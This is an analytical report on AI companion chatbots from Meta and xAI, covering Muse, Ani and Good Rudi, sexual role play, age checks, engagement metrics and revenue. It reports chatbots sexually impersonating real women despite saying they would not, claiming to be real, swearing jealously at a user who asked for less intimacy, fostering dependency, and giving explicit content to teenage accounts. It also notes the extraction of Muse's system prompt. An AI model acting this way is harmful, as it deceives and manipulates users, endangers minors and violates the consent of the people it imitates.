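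Within weeks, some users were treating it as a partner. РБК-Україна's *Водять у кіно та роблять коханцем*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the American site Futurism, describes a user who took an agent named Shine to the cinema, photographed the film for it during the showing, and later announced their wedding. Other users said long philosophical conversations had brought out a romantic side.

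On 12 October the technology magazine WIRED published tests in which Muse held sexually explicit conversations but would not produce explicit images or video. PCW Plus' *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni* names the tester as the journalist Reece Rogers and contrasts the conversations with the cuddly mascot Meta uses to advertise the app. According to Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026), a Meta spokeswoman did not call this a fault and cited Muse's system prompt, which states that adult sexual expression is legal and that the model should respect whatever intensity the user chooses.

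A month later, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported a test of role play involving a real person. Vanniall, an adult performer whose fans had told her that they practised talking to her with chatbots, posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. Muse agreed to play Vanniall. It refused a request that the character never say no, and it also refused to infer from Vanniall's professional work what she would agree to in private.

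Vanniall then proposed a character called Vee, "inspired" by her. Muse replied that it could invent someone with broadly similar traits but couldn't rename Vanniall and keep her identity. According to Infobae, it then kept her identity anyway. It used public photographs to generate pictures that closely resembled her and even showed a necklace that held her kitten's ashes. Within a few messages, the character moved from ordinary talk to insistent flirting, and then to a sexual encounter at the convention booth. A fan had recently grabbed Vanniall at a real convention and tried to pull her towards the toilets. At the end, she told Muse that this amounted to playing her, and it agreed.

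The journalist Samantha Cole repeated the test on herself, using a new account that held almost no information about her. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women*, she told Muse to play her at a party where she was attracted to a stranger, and its replies became explicit after a few prompts. It didn't mention the difference between a real person and a character inspired by one. It also made a picture of her from a publicity photograph it found online, but refused to make a more explicit one. When she asked whether the real Cole would approve, it said she probably wouldn't.

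Meta did not respond to 404 Media's specific findings. It pointed to its general statement that Muse is for people over 18, allows adult conversations in a private setting if the user chooses them, and doesn't block lawful adult behaviour.

This is a reasonable position for an adult who wants explicit fiction about invented people. Many novels contain it, and a company that refused to write it would be imposing its own taste. The position is less reasonable for imitations of Vanniall and Cole, who weren't the ones choosing. Whether such an imitation is lawful may depend on how a court applies the rights some US states give people over the commercial use of their likeness. Vanniall had also complained to WIRED that Meta penalises human performers on Instagram for far milder material than Muse writes. The privacy is also limited. Axios reported at the launch that Meta could use the queries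 people sent to its models unless they opted out.

The defence also depends on keeping children out. Meta's statement, as Infobae reports it, includes the age limit but not how the company checks ages. РБК-Україна comments that technology companies still lack effective ways to keep minors away from such features. If Muse relies on a date of birth that the user types in, it has the same weakness as the version of Meta AI the Journal tested.

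### How an agent that flirts differs from a companion

Meta wrote Big sis Billie as a confidante, and the chatbot flirted with a man who had typed one letter. Muse is meant for errands, and its prompt leaves sexual talk up to the user. That is a large difference in principle, but its effect depends on what the model treats as the user's choice. Vanniall, as the fan, had asked for an intimate meeting, but by her account the character then escalated every advance instead of waiting for her next request.

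An agent also has access to much more information about a user than a persona, which has the conversation, its notes and whatever profile data the company supplies. Muse, for example, can read a user's email and messages. Karan Joshi, a security researcher, got Muse to reveal its internal instructions. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports that they describe an hourly process for building a page on every person in the user's life, with space for ways to strengthen each relationship. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, which relays an investigation by TIME, adds that Muse learns inside jokes and which kinds of nudge a user responds to. Agents can send Meta what they learn about persuasive nudges, with identifying details removed. Meta says it doesn't share a user's Muse data with its advertising system.

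Much of this is useful to an assistant, but it would also give a romantic companion unusually detailed knowledge of the user. According to РБК-Україна, specialists at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, warned that storing intimate chats alongside passwords and card numbers exposes people to hacking and blackmail. In *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Reuters reported finding more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour. One employee's Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she said she had never connected to it. Another employee's Muse added what looked like a stranger's bank balances to a message about fishing weather. Meta called these isolated incidents and said that the model had invented the information in many of the apparent mix-ups.

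Muse may also be harder to leave than Billie, because someone who stops using Muse may have to find another way to manage their calendar.

### How common is this behaviour?

These tests show that the chatbots could do these things, often with little effort from the tester, but they can't show how often it happened to ordinary users. The Journal reported having hundreds of conversations but didn't say how many went wrong, and Reuters and Common Sense Media published no totals. Testers also choose subjects likely to cause trouble, because their aim is to find faults.

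If one in 10,000 ordinary conversations turned into sexual role play with a minor, a reporter who held 300 would have about a 3% chance of seeing it. A service with a million conversations a day would produce 100 cases daily. A fault can therefore affect many people and still be too rare for a journalist to find by chance, though a tester who looks for it may find it every time.

How much a tester had to steer the chatbot is therefore a clue to how common a behaviour is. Billie and the other personas flirted and claimed to be real after small talk, with Wongbandue and again with the Reuters reporter, so those behaviours were probably common in those characters. Sexual role play with users who said they were minors took a little pushing. The suicide planning came up when testers were working through a list of dangerous subjects, so it could be very rare.

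The New Mexico case made public a failure rate from Meta's own tests. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor there and an expert witness in the case, cited internal results in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) attributes the failures to a product that Meta had not released. If so, the figure is evidence that Meta knew how badly a chatbot could perform, but not of what teenagers encountered on Instagram. The 67% was also the worst result, probably on prompts that testers had written to provoke a failure.

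Meta called the Journal's findings hypothetical, which is a claim about how often the behavior occurs, but the reply the Journal printed contains no figures. A random sample of real conversations from accounts registered to teenagers would give a much better answer, and Meta is the only company that could draw one.

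## How do the Grok companions work?

xAI wrote jealousy and sexual talk into the system prompt for Ani, its best-known companion. It would therefore struggle to blame them on poor enforcement or on bad examples in a rule book, as Meta did for much of its chatbots' worst behaviour. xAI also built a game around the conversation, in which a user who keeps talking reaches higher levels and can strip Ani down to lingerie.

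### The characters, and who had to pay

| Companion | Character | First available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ani | Anime-style woman of 22 in a black dress, who flirts | July 2025 |
| Good Rudi | Red panda who tells bedtime stories in a soft voice | July 2025 |
| Bad Rudi | The same red panda, who now swears at the user | July 2025 |
| Valentine | Man of about 27 with a vaguely British accent, who flirts and talks about his travels | Summer 2025 |
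| Mika | Given to banter about adventures | By February 2026 |
| Kai | Relaxed male friend in streetwear | Early 2026, according to one blog |

The later dates are less certain. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (2025), Conger reports that xAI unveiled Valentine in July along with Ani, but early testers found a male character that the app still marked as coming soon. Kai appears only in *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), by a blogger who had used the companions for more than ten weeks. The blogger describes the app in detail but calls the red panda a raccoon and gets the launch characters wrong, so Kai needs better confirmation.

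Grok had five companions in February 2026 and perhaps six in April. It is unclear whether xAI still offers all of them in December 2026. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend* reported that, at the launch, Musk hinted users might soon be able to design their own, but the blogger found no way to do so nine months later.

Early reports disagree about whether the companions required a subscription. Musk had announced them for subscribers, but Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* reports that Ani and Rudi were free in the iPhone app. Smith, in *I fell for an AI*, describes chatting with Valentine for a few days in the autumn of 2025 before paying for a subscription and finding that it changed little. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), whose testers used both free and paid accounts that winter, lists "increased access to companion features"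 among the subscriber benefits.

xAI announced the companions as a paid feature, but people who used the app found that free users could soon talk to them up to a limit, and subscribers could talk for longer. One blogger put the free limit at 15 to 20 exchanges a day in April 2026, up from a handful in February. In the same post, the blogger wrote that the companions came to Android phones in March 2026.

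### One cycle of use with Ani

A system prompt tells each companion how to behave. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained the companions' prompts from the source code of Grok's website and verified them for the Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (2026). Ani's prompt included the line "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It described the character as possessive, extremely jealous and always a little aroused, and told it to shout expletives when it felt jealous.

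The prompts for other companions dealt more directly with holding attention. One called for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". Another instructed the companion to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. The second is ordinary advice for keeping a conversation going. The first is more unusual because xAI made leaving users wanting more part of the goal, and a conversation can be very good without doing that.

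The biggest difference between xAI and Meta is that xAI's prompts told characters it had designed itself how to behave, while Meta's content standards only described which replies the company would tolerate. xAI did, however, intend Ani for adults.

Users of the app meet Ani by entering a birth year that makes them an adult and picking the character from a short list. Soft jazz plays and hearts float up the screen. Users can talk or type, change Ani's outfit and hair, or tap a ready-made message such as "surprise me". Ani called the Tom's Guide tester its favourite person in its first lines and flirted however flatly he answered. But when he ignored the flirting, it would discuss any subject he raised, including a ranking of the Teletubbies. So Ani's prompt makes flirting a strong default, but a determined user can override it.

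The app scores users as they talk to a companion. According to online guides that Conger consulted, users earn points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams, and for remembering what they discussed before. Common Sense Media likewise found that users raised their relationship level by spending time talking and by doing things the companion "likes". The blogger gives the only detailed account of the scoring, with five levels and a range from minus 10 to plus 15. Users scored well for showing curiosity about the character, but not for generic compliments. Between February and April 2026, xAI apparently made the scoring more lenient, so that users reached the third level in two or three days of regular use instead of four or five, and lost fewer points for a blunt message.

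Charming messages raise a score like this faster, but sending more messages raises it more reliably, because that works for anyone whose messages earn more than zero points on average. At an average of three points each, 20 messages earn 60 points and 100 earn 300.

Higher levels unlock more sexual content, including the lingerie, but flirting and romance seem to be available from the start. Ani proposed "something racy" to the Tom's Guide tester in his first session. A user named Carlos told Conger that Ani soon implies that it loves you, and that it starts role-playing at any mention of role play.

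Two other features, streaks and notifications, bring users back after a conversation ends. In most apps, a streak is an unbroken run of days on which someone has used the product. Common Sense Media found that keeping up a streak with a companion unlocked clothing for it. Users can earn points by talking whenever they like, but they lose a streak if they skip a day. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue a conversation, and some of these invited them back into a sexual scene.

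When the Tom's Guide tester returned to the app after a while away, Ani told him how slowly time passed without him, and then the conversation and the scoring resumed. A reply like that costs the company nothing extra, and it makes an ordinary absence sound like neglect.

### When a user wants less

Carlos had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day when he told it that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. By his account it "went berserk", swearing at him and expressing jealousy. When he pointed out that it was an AI companion and that he had a real life, it reacted as though he had insulted it. In August 2025 he deleted his chat history, which erased its memory of him.

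This is only one man's recollection, but it closely matches the prompt. A model instructed to be possessive and to shout expletives when jealous will probably do so when a user mentions a wife. Carlos had asked for a reasonable change, but the instructions made the model less likely to comply.

Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi AI, defended such products in general. He told Conger that a user can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app", which makes it a safer place to explore desire than a meeting with another person. He also said that many of Nomi's users are divorced or widowed and talk to their companions about much besides sex. His point about safety is a good one, since users don't have to fear a jealous chatbot's temper as they might a partner's. It's weaker for a companion that sends notifications, because closing the app doesn't stop them.

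A companion can also reject its user. Smith, whose husband was away for two weeks, had flirted with Valentine for days, and Valentine had suggested ways to include the husband. Then one night it rejected Smith for crossing a line. The underlying model's training and limits can override a companion's character without warning, which may upset the user as much as the jealousy does.

The companions also worked less smoothly than their prompts suggest. Ani told the Tom's Guide tester that it was two in the morning when it was nine, and once referred to the previous year as 2040. The blogger found that Ani began to repeat phrases after 20 or 30 minutes and forgot details within a single long session. Smith found that background noise interrupted the voice recognition, so he used the app only when he was alone.

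Some people became attached anyway. A woman named Vivian told Conger that she talked to Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, and that she was happier, was wearing make-up again and had gone back to writing poetry. Another user, Diego Garrido, talked to Ani daily because he admired Musk and wanted to help improve the product.

### How xAI made them

Garrido was also in a private group chat where Ani's users gave feedback to xAI employees. The company's own human data team did most of the work, overseeing hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs so that engineers can improve Grok.

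In the spring of 2025, a few weeks before Musk left his job in the US government, xAI asked members of this team to sign a waiver warning that they would encounter sexual, violent and disturbing material that might traumatise them. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Human resources later sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit content.

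xAI had originally told workers on several teams to skip sexual material, according to three people who spoke to the Post, so as not to teach the chatbot how to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that rule had changed. An employee who worked on recognising speech said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. A manager described a stream of lewd audio, some of it from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas. The Wall Street Journal has reported that xAI also asked its staff to supply their own faces and voices for the companions.

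A prompt can only bring out what a model is able to do, but the company can use workers' ratings of sexual conversations to make the model better at them. xAI therefore appears to have shaped its companions through training as well as prompts, although the Post's sources didn't link every one of these tasks to Ani.

Business Insider reported that some workers reviewing explicit content had come across AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told the site that a company that doesn't draw a hard line at unpleasant material faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". A company that allows sexual content has to judge case by case whether the people depicted are adults and whether they are real, while one that bans it can block anything that looks sexual. According to the Post, xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three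 people for most of 2025.

Several of the Post's sources attributed the change to the company's willingness to produce whatever would attract and keep users. At the time, Musk was promoting "user active seconds", a measure of time spent talking. Sexual uses seem popular. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relays a report that they make up well over half of Grok's traffic.

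### Common Sense Media's tests with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media (2026) announced on 27 January that Grok was not safe for teenagers. Its testers had used accounts for users aged 13 to 17 from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. They tested the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account on X, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. In the app, they sometimes gave a teenager's true age and sometimes a false one.

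xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17. The website didn't ask for an age at all. The app asked, and believed the answer. A teenager who told the truth got the default chat, two children's voice modes for stories and trivia, and one companion, Good Rudi. A teenager who typed an adult's birth date got everything, including Ani.

Grok also did not change its behavior when testers gave signs that they were minors, such as mentioning classes, teachers and parents. It occasionally asked whether the user was 18, and continued if the user said yes. Meta's assistant had shown a similar weakness, but Meta had at least built a separate version for accounts registered to teenagers. Common Sense Media found no parental controls on Grok.

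Common Sense Media reports that a child could reach the adult companions on the website without an age check, but the blogger wrote in April that the companions worked only on phones. Common Sense Media is the more careful source, and the Post found the companions' prompts in the website's code. The site may have offered the characters without the animation.

In long test conversations, Good Rudi, the red panda that xAI provided for teenagers, began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and to produce explicit sexual content, even in Kids Mode. Testers also got it to take part in simulated relationships.

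A parent who checked the first ten minutes would have seen nothing wrong. In a long chat, the original prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model is continuing, so the model's writing can drift. That could turn a story about a dragon into something unsuitable, but it wouldn't normally change the voice. If separate software chooses the voice, as is common, the app itself must have lost track of which character was active. This would mean that xAI ran the children's companion and the adult ones on a shared system with little to keep them apart.

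The companions also acted possessively, compared themselves with testers' real friends, and presented themselves as more understanding and easier to reach. They claimed to be real and to think about the user between conversations. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed at once. When testers described worrying feelings, companions offered their own company instead of suggesting a parent or counsellor. Grok's ordinary chat could behave similarly. In one exchange, it agreed that a tester's friends were government plants and that real bonds exist only "between two awake minds like us".

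The @grok account on X gave shorter replies, showed less empathy and did less to build a relationship, though it often ended with a question to keep the exchange going. Its rules on content were looser than the app's. Most people on X therefore encounter a version of Grok that is ruder than the companions and less likely to make them fond of it.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that its assessment describes Grok as it was on 16 January 2026, and that xAI may have changed it since. It also acknowledges that the testers may have missed some harmful replies, because there were so many combinations of mode, plan and platform to cover. They avoided sophisticated tricks for getting round safeguards, which makes their results more relevant to ordinary teenagers. But the description of the method doesn't include the number of conversations, and "prolonged" is the only indication of how long Good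 Rudi took to change. The length matters because a fault that appears after six hours would affect far fewer children than one that appears after 40 minutes.

The assessment also states as fact that xAI designed the companions to create dependency, but its tests can't show what xAI intended. Language-learning apps commonly use streaks and levels too, and few people accuse their makers of wanting dependent users. The prompts that the Post published a few days later are better evidence of intent. They support the narrower claim that xAI wanted its companions to hold people's attention and told at least one of them to demand devotion.

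### What xAI and Musk have said

xAI did not reply when Conger asked about the companions and their safeguards. Neither xAI nor Musk responded to the Post's detailed list of questions. The nearest thing to an official description of the content is a line in Grok's terms of service, which Common Sense Media quotes, warning that the service may include "some suggestive dialogue, coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence".

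Musk has been more forthcoming on X, where he urged his followers to try the companions and posted a clip of Ani dancing in underwear. He has said they will help people strengthen their real-world connections. In August 2025 he predicted that they would, "counter-intuitively", raise the birth rate, which he worries is low enough to threaten civilisation.

xAI told Ani, its main character, to be extremely jealous of users, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted them to find partners. Ani swore at Carlos when he mentioned his wife. Ani might still help some users find a partner. A shy person could practise flirting with her and then try it with someone else, and Vivian's renewed interest in music and make-up fits this idea to a small extent.

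The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, did comment on sexual content in November 2026, in response to lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon. The lawsuits followed the scandal that January over images of undressed people on X. The company told the press that sexual content involving minors, "whether real or AI-generated, is abhorrent", according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. The statement was about images of children and of people who had not consented, and the quoted parts don't mention the companions.

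### Grok Bot, an assistant that declined

In August 2026 the company launched Grok Bot, a very different product. It is an agent like Meta's Muse, and the company promoted it as "AI teammates you can give real work to". Several bots can run at once, share a cloud computer and message one another. Each appears as a simple shape with eyes. In WIRED's test, Grok Bot declined sexual chat, while Muse went along with it.

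xAI also has no obvious reason to make Grok Bot keep people talking. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Cuts Users Off Grok Bot Amid Worry Over Cost*, only paying customers can use it, and each question uses up part of a weekly allowance. One user complained of running out with four days to go. A long conversation with Ani earns the user points, whereas one with Grok Bot brings the user closer to losing access for the week.

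But the refusal is weak evidence that Musk's company changed its mind, because the model that refused may not have been Grok. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 October that Musk was bringing in outside models, including one from Anthropic, to get users "the best outcome". WIRED published its test of Muse five days later. If Claude was answering by then, Anthropic's training may explain the refusal better than any decision by Musk's company.

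## Did usage targets shape these products?

The prompts for xAI's companions instructed them to hold people's attention, but they don't show whether that instruction came from a company-wide push for more use or from one employee's taste for melodrama. People who worked at xAI and Meta describe such a push at both companies, and guidelines for Meta's contractors listed user retention as one aim of a new feature. No reporter appears to have published a document setting a numerical target for either company's companions, so the evidence that a target shaped them is less direct.

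The best evidence would be an internal company document written before the company had to defend itself. Named witnesses who saw what they describe are the next best. Anonymous sources may be just as accurate, but readers can't judge their motives or tell whether two articles rely on the same person. A product's design is the weakest evidence of a company's motive, because the company may copy a feature such as a streak without much thought.

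### "User active seconds" at xAI

After leaving his US government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He wanted Grok to be more popular. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in meeting after meeting he promoted user active seconds, the new measure of time spent talking to Grok.

The choice of measure affects which users look valuable. Suppose one person gets a recipe from Grok and leaves after 40 seconds, while another talks to Ani for an hour. Each counts as one daily user, but measured by time spent, Ani's user counts 90 times as much. A company that judged its features by time spent would favour companions even if nobody had set out to. It might also treat a better recipe answer as a failure because the user left sooner.

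Neither person is quoted giving a target figure or describing a decision about Ani that depended on the measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola* (2026) comes closest to showing a link. It cites former employees who said Musk personally oversaw the design of a sexually charged chatbot, presumably Ani, to spur engagement. These employees are also anonymous, and some may have spoken to the Post as well.

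The published extracts of the waiver that xAI asked its staff to sign give no reason for the change. The workers themselves drew the link to attracting users. xAI sent out the waiver some weeks before Musk left the government, and he seems to have campaigned for the "user active seconds" measure mainly after he left. If so, xAI was preparing for sexual material before most of that campaign, and the measure may have encouraged the change without starting it.

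Some staff objected. Two people said safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Those teams also had trouble finding out whom to tell at xAI. xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI. In early December 2025, three senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced they were leaving.

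If these accounts are accurate, managers knew about the risk and went ahead anyway. But the warnings concerned images, and a company can neglect safety because it is in a hurry or dislikes restrictions, even if it has no target for how much time users spend. xAI did start recruiting more safety staff after the image scandal in January.

The companions' prompts are therefore better evidence than the former employees' accounts, and xAI gave the Post no explanation to set against them.

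### How much of Grok's use is sexual?

In June 2026, the technology site The Information reported that sexual uses make up well over half of Grok's traffic, based on an estimate by two former xAI employees. The estimate included pornographic images, videos and role-play chats, among other things, according to The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*.

This is weak evidence, and even weaker for companions. Outsiders can't check how the two employees got the figure or how recent their knowledge was. The January images had embarrassed and disturbed some of xAI's researchers, so people who left may be inclined to estimate high. "Traffic" could also mean requests, minutes or computing work, and the share could be very different for each, because a short video takes far more computing than a sentence of flirtatious chat.

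Images might account for most of the sexual content. According to SpaceX's filings, Grok generated 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026. The images average about 85 a month for each of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features monthly. If most of those images were sexual, sexual content could make up more than half of the total even if hardly anyone had talked to Ani.

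By contrast, the public exchanges on X that Mei and colleagues sampled were mostly requests for information and fact-checks. Both findings could be right, because the sample left out private chats in the app and ended in November 2025, before xAI built its image-editing tools into X. The estimate makes it plausible that sexual content was a large part of Grok's use by 2026, but how much of that involved the companions is unknown.

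### Zuckerberg's complaints about boring chatbots

Meta began with strict limits on racy conversation, which suited a company that sells advertising and admits users from the age of 13. The Wall Street Journal traced the loosening of these limits to Defcon, a large hackers' conference, in 2023. Contestants there tried to make companies' chatbots misbehave. This was much harder with Meta's chatbot than with its rivals', but Meta's was also more boring. Product managers afterwards told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta then loosened its rules, including by allowing explicit content in romantic role play.

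In the autumn of 2024, Zuckerberg complained that managers were too slow to make the chatbots humanlike. He asked why the bots couldn't draw on a user's profile, start conversations with their creators or join a video call. He also asked why they needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with his remarks. At a staff meeting in January 2025, he urged employees not to repeat the company's mistake with short videos, which it had at first dismissed as not social enough.

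Some characters were using users' personal details by the time the Journal tested them in early 2025. One told a reporter based in Oakland, California, that it was from Oakland too, and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. Product leaders said they were comfortable with the balance between usage and propriety, which frustrated safety staff. The leaders' statement at least suggests that they were weighing usage against propriety.

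Horwitz later reported for Reuters that current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots thought the content standards reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious and for restrictions that had made the chatbots boring. This may not be independent confirmation, because Horwitz had also written the Journal's article before he moved to Reuters and may have gone back to the same people.

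The messages in the New Mexico case are better evidence that Zuckerberg pushed for looser rules, because Reuters could quote from records made at the time. But the quoted passages give choice and non-censorship as the principle, and none mentions time spent or retention, so the claim that he did it to increase engagement still depends on anonymous sources.

Meta denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, and it had no comment for Reuters on his instructions about chatbots. In public, Zuckerberg has given a kinder reason for building them. As Horwitz recounts, he has said that most people have far fewer friendships than they would like. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that chatbots probably wouldn't replace human relationships, but that he expected them to add to people's social lives once the technology improved and the stigma faded. He may well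 be sincere, but a lonely person who finds a chatbot helpful will also use it a great deal, so trying to relieve loneliness and trying to increase usage might lead to much the same product.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz on the record that the best way to sustain use over time is "to prey on our deepest desires to be seen". She connected this with the way social networks encourage use to sell advertising. Lee left Meta in 2023, before most of these events, and she was making an argument about the industry's incentives rather than describing an instruction she had seen.

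### When Meta's chatbots could write first

In July 2025 Business Insider described leaked guidelines for training user-made AI Studio characters to message people who hadn't just written to them. Alignerr, a data-labelling firm working with Meta, called this Project Omni. According to the guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

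That sentence is the best evidence of a usage goal at Meta, because it comes from a working document for the people who were training the chatbots. The wording may be Alignerr's and not Meta's. But Meta confirmed that it was testing the messages, according to TechCrunch's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, and a character could send one only under these conditions:

- The user had started a conversation with it.
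- The user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days.
- The follow-up came within those 14 days.
- If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the character sent no more.

In one example, a message from a character called The Maestro of Movie Magic says it hopes the user is having "a harmonious day", asks about new soundtracks and offers to recommend a film. Freelance workers simulated such messages in an internal Meta tool and judged their quality, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. The messages had to be friendly, relevant, and consistent with the character and the earlier conversation. They had to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had brought them up.

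These limits are fairly strict by the standards of phone notifications, but they mostly protect people who have lost interest. Someone who talks to a character every evening will always have sent five messages in the past two weeks, and someone who is trying to stop could still get a follow-up during the first two weeks. The exception for emotional subjects also means that if a user has confided in a character about a divorce, for example, the character may bring it up again.

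Meta's spokesperson said the feature let people "continue exploring topics of interest and engage in more meaningful conversations". A film fan might enjoy the Maestro's message, but users could already continue a conversation whenever they liked by writing to the character. The feature added a prompt to return for people who might not otherwise have done so.

The test also resembles what Zuckerberg had suggested the previous autumn, when he asked why chatbots couldn't message people first. No published extract connects his question to the test, but both are consistent with the stated aim of retention. Meta declined to tell Business Insider which of the features had reached the public.

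### Did it work?

Grok became much more popular, but the available figures are poor evidence about its companions. They come from three analytics firms, as reported by Kantrowitz, Siddiqui and colleagues, and IBTimes UK:

| Period | Estimate for the Grok app | Firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 1.6% of daily US users of chatbot apps | Apptopia |
| December 2025 | 12.0% of daily US users of chatbot apps | Apptopia |
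| January 2026 | 15.2% of daily US users of chatbot apps | Apptopia |
| Late December 2025 | About 500,000 downloads a day | Apptopia |
| Early January 2026 | Close to 1 million downloads a day | Apptopia |
| 1–19 January 2026 | Daily downloads up 72% on the same part of December | Sensor Tower |
| January 2026 | More than 20 million downloads in the month | AppMagic |
| April 2026 | About 8.3 million downloads in the month | AppMagic |

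The surge in January coincided with the image scandal. xAI had built its editing tools into X in December, and people used them to undress real women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Ani had been available for almost six months by then, so it is unlikely to explain the sudden jump.

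The surge also did not last. Grok's downloads averaged about 277,000 a day in April, compared with 500,000 a day in late December. If AppMagic and Apptopia count in roughly the same way, downloads had fallen well below their pre-scandal level.

Grok's share of daily users rose by 13.6 percentage points in a year, and 10.4 of those points came before January. The companions arrived in the middle of that earlier period and may have helped. But xAI was also promoting Grok on X and in Tesla's cars, and these figures don't show whether growth sped up after Ani appeared in July.

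Downloads are the wrong measure for a companion, because a download counts once whether the user talks to Ani for an hour every night or deletes the app the next day. If points and streaks worked, they would raise time spent per user and retention. Musk's measure would have given xAI the time spent per user, but the company doesn't seem to have published it for companions. The share of American AI users who pay for Grok barely changed in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so the companions don't seem to have brought in many subscribers.

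There is even less evidence for Meta. In April 2025 the Journal described Meta's chatbots as not yet hugely popular among the company's three billion users. Meta doesn't appear to have published any results from the proactive messages. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), thought the messages could be very powerful if Meta got their quality, frequency and relevance right, but he also saw a risk that people would find them annoying and intrusive.

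### Other explanations

A push for usage is one plausible reason for these products, but there are others. Those explain the sexual content fairly well, but the streaks and follow-up messages less well.

Both men were trying to catch up with competitors. Grok had long sat dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app store rankings, which bothered Musk, who claimed that the major companies were colluding against it. Zuckerberg himself brought up Snapchat and TikTok. But this motive is hard to separate from a usage target, because a company catches up in consumer apps by getting people to use its own. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that AI companies were trying to show that their user bases were growing and that they had things people might pay for. xAI had a further reason to offer sexual images and videos, since OpenAI, Anthropic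 and Google wouldn't make them.

Musk's taste probably influenced Ani a good deal. He has marketed Tesla's cars as "S3XY" and once proposed a university with a lewd acronym. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is in a custody dispute with him over their child, said he often showed her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and unapologetic. She has an obvious grievance, but she is a named source describing messages she says she saw. Musk's sense of humour could explain Ani's lace choker and swearing, but it less obviously explains a score that rises as the user keeps talking.

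A belief in adult freedom could also explain these products. According to a former employee cited in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. He has defended letting Grok show imaginary adults topless by comparing it to an R-rated film. Zuckerberg's appeal to choice may also have reflected conviction, or it may only have been how he wanted Meta to present its decision. Believing in adult freedom is a good reason to allow sexual role play, but it should also favour letting people leave in peace, and Ani swore at a married man who asked for less intimacy.

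The evidence for user demand is better. Meta's product staff repeatedly tried to steer people towards planning holidays, talking about sport and getting help with history homework, but people familiar with the work told the Journal that companionship remained the main use of its personas. Herald Business reported that even xAI's programming model has received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because it costs less than the general one. A coding model has no flirtatious character that could prompt such requests, so these users must have already wanted the material.

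Demand explains why a company would offer romance to people who ask for it, but not why Big sis Billie flirted with Thongbue Wongbandue, who hadn't asked for any.

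## How does companion chat earn money?

Neither Meta nor SpaceX appears to publish what its companions earn, but both disclose enough about the rest of their business to give a rough idea of what an extra hour of chat is worth to them. For Meta, what users reveal in that hour probably matters more than the time they spend chatting.

### Where the money comes from now

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of that, or about 98%, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*.

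Meta showed 10% more ads than a year before. The number of people using its apps each day rose only 3%, so each person saw about 7% more ads on average. The average price of an ad rose 14%, so higher prices added more to revenue than extra ads did. Prices can rise because more advertisers are bidding, but they also rise when Meta gets better at finding people who will buy. Information about users can therefore be worth money to Meta even if they don't spend more time in its apps.

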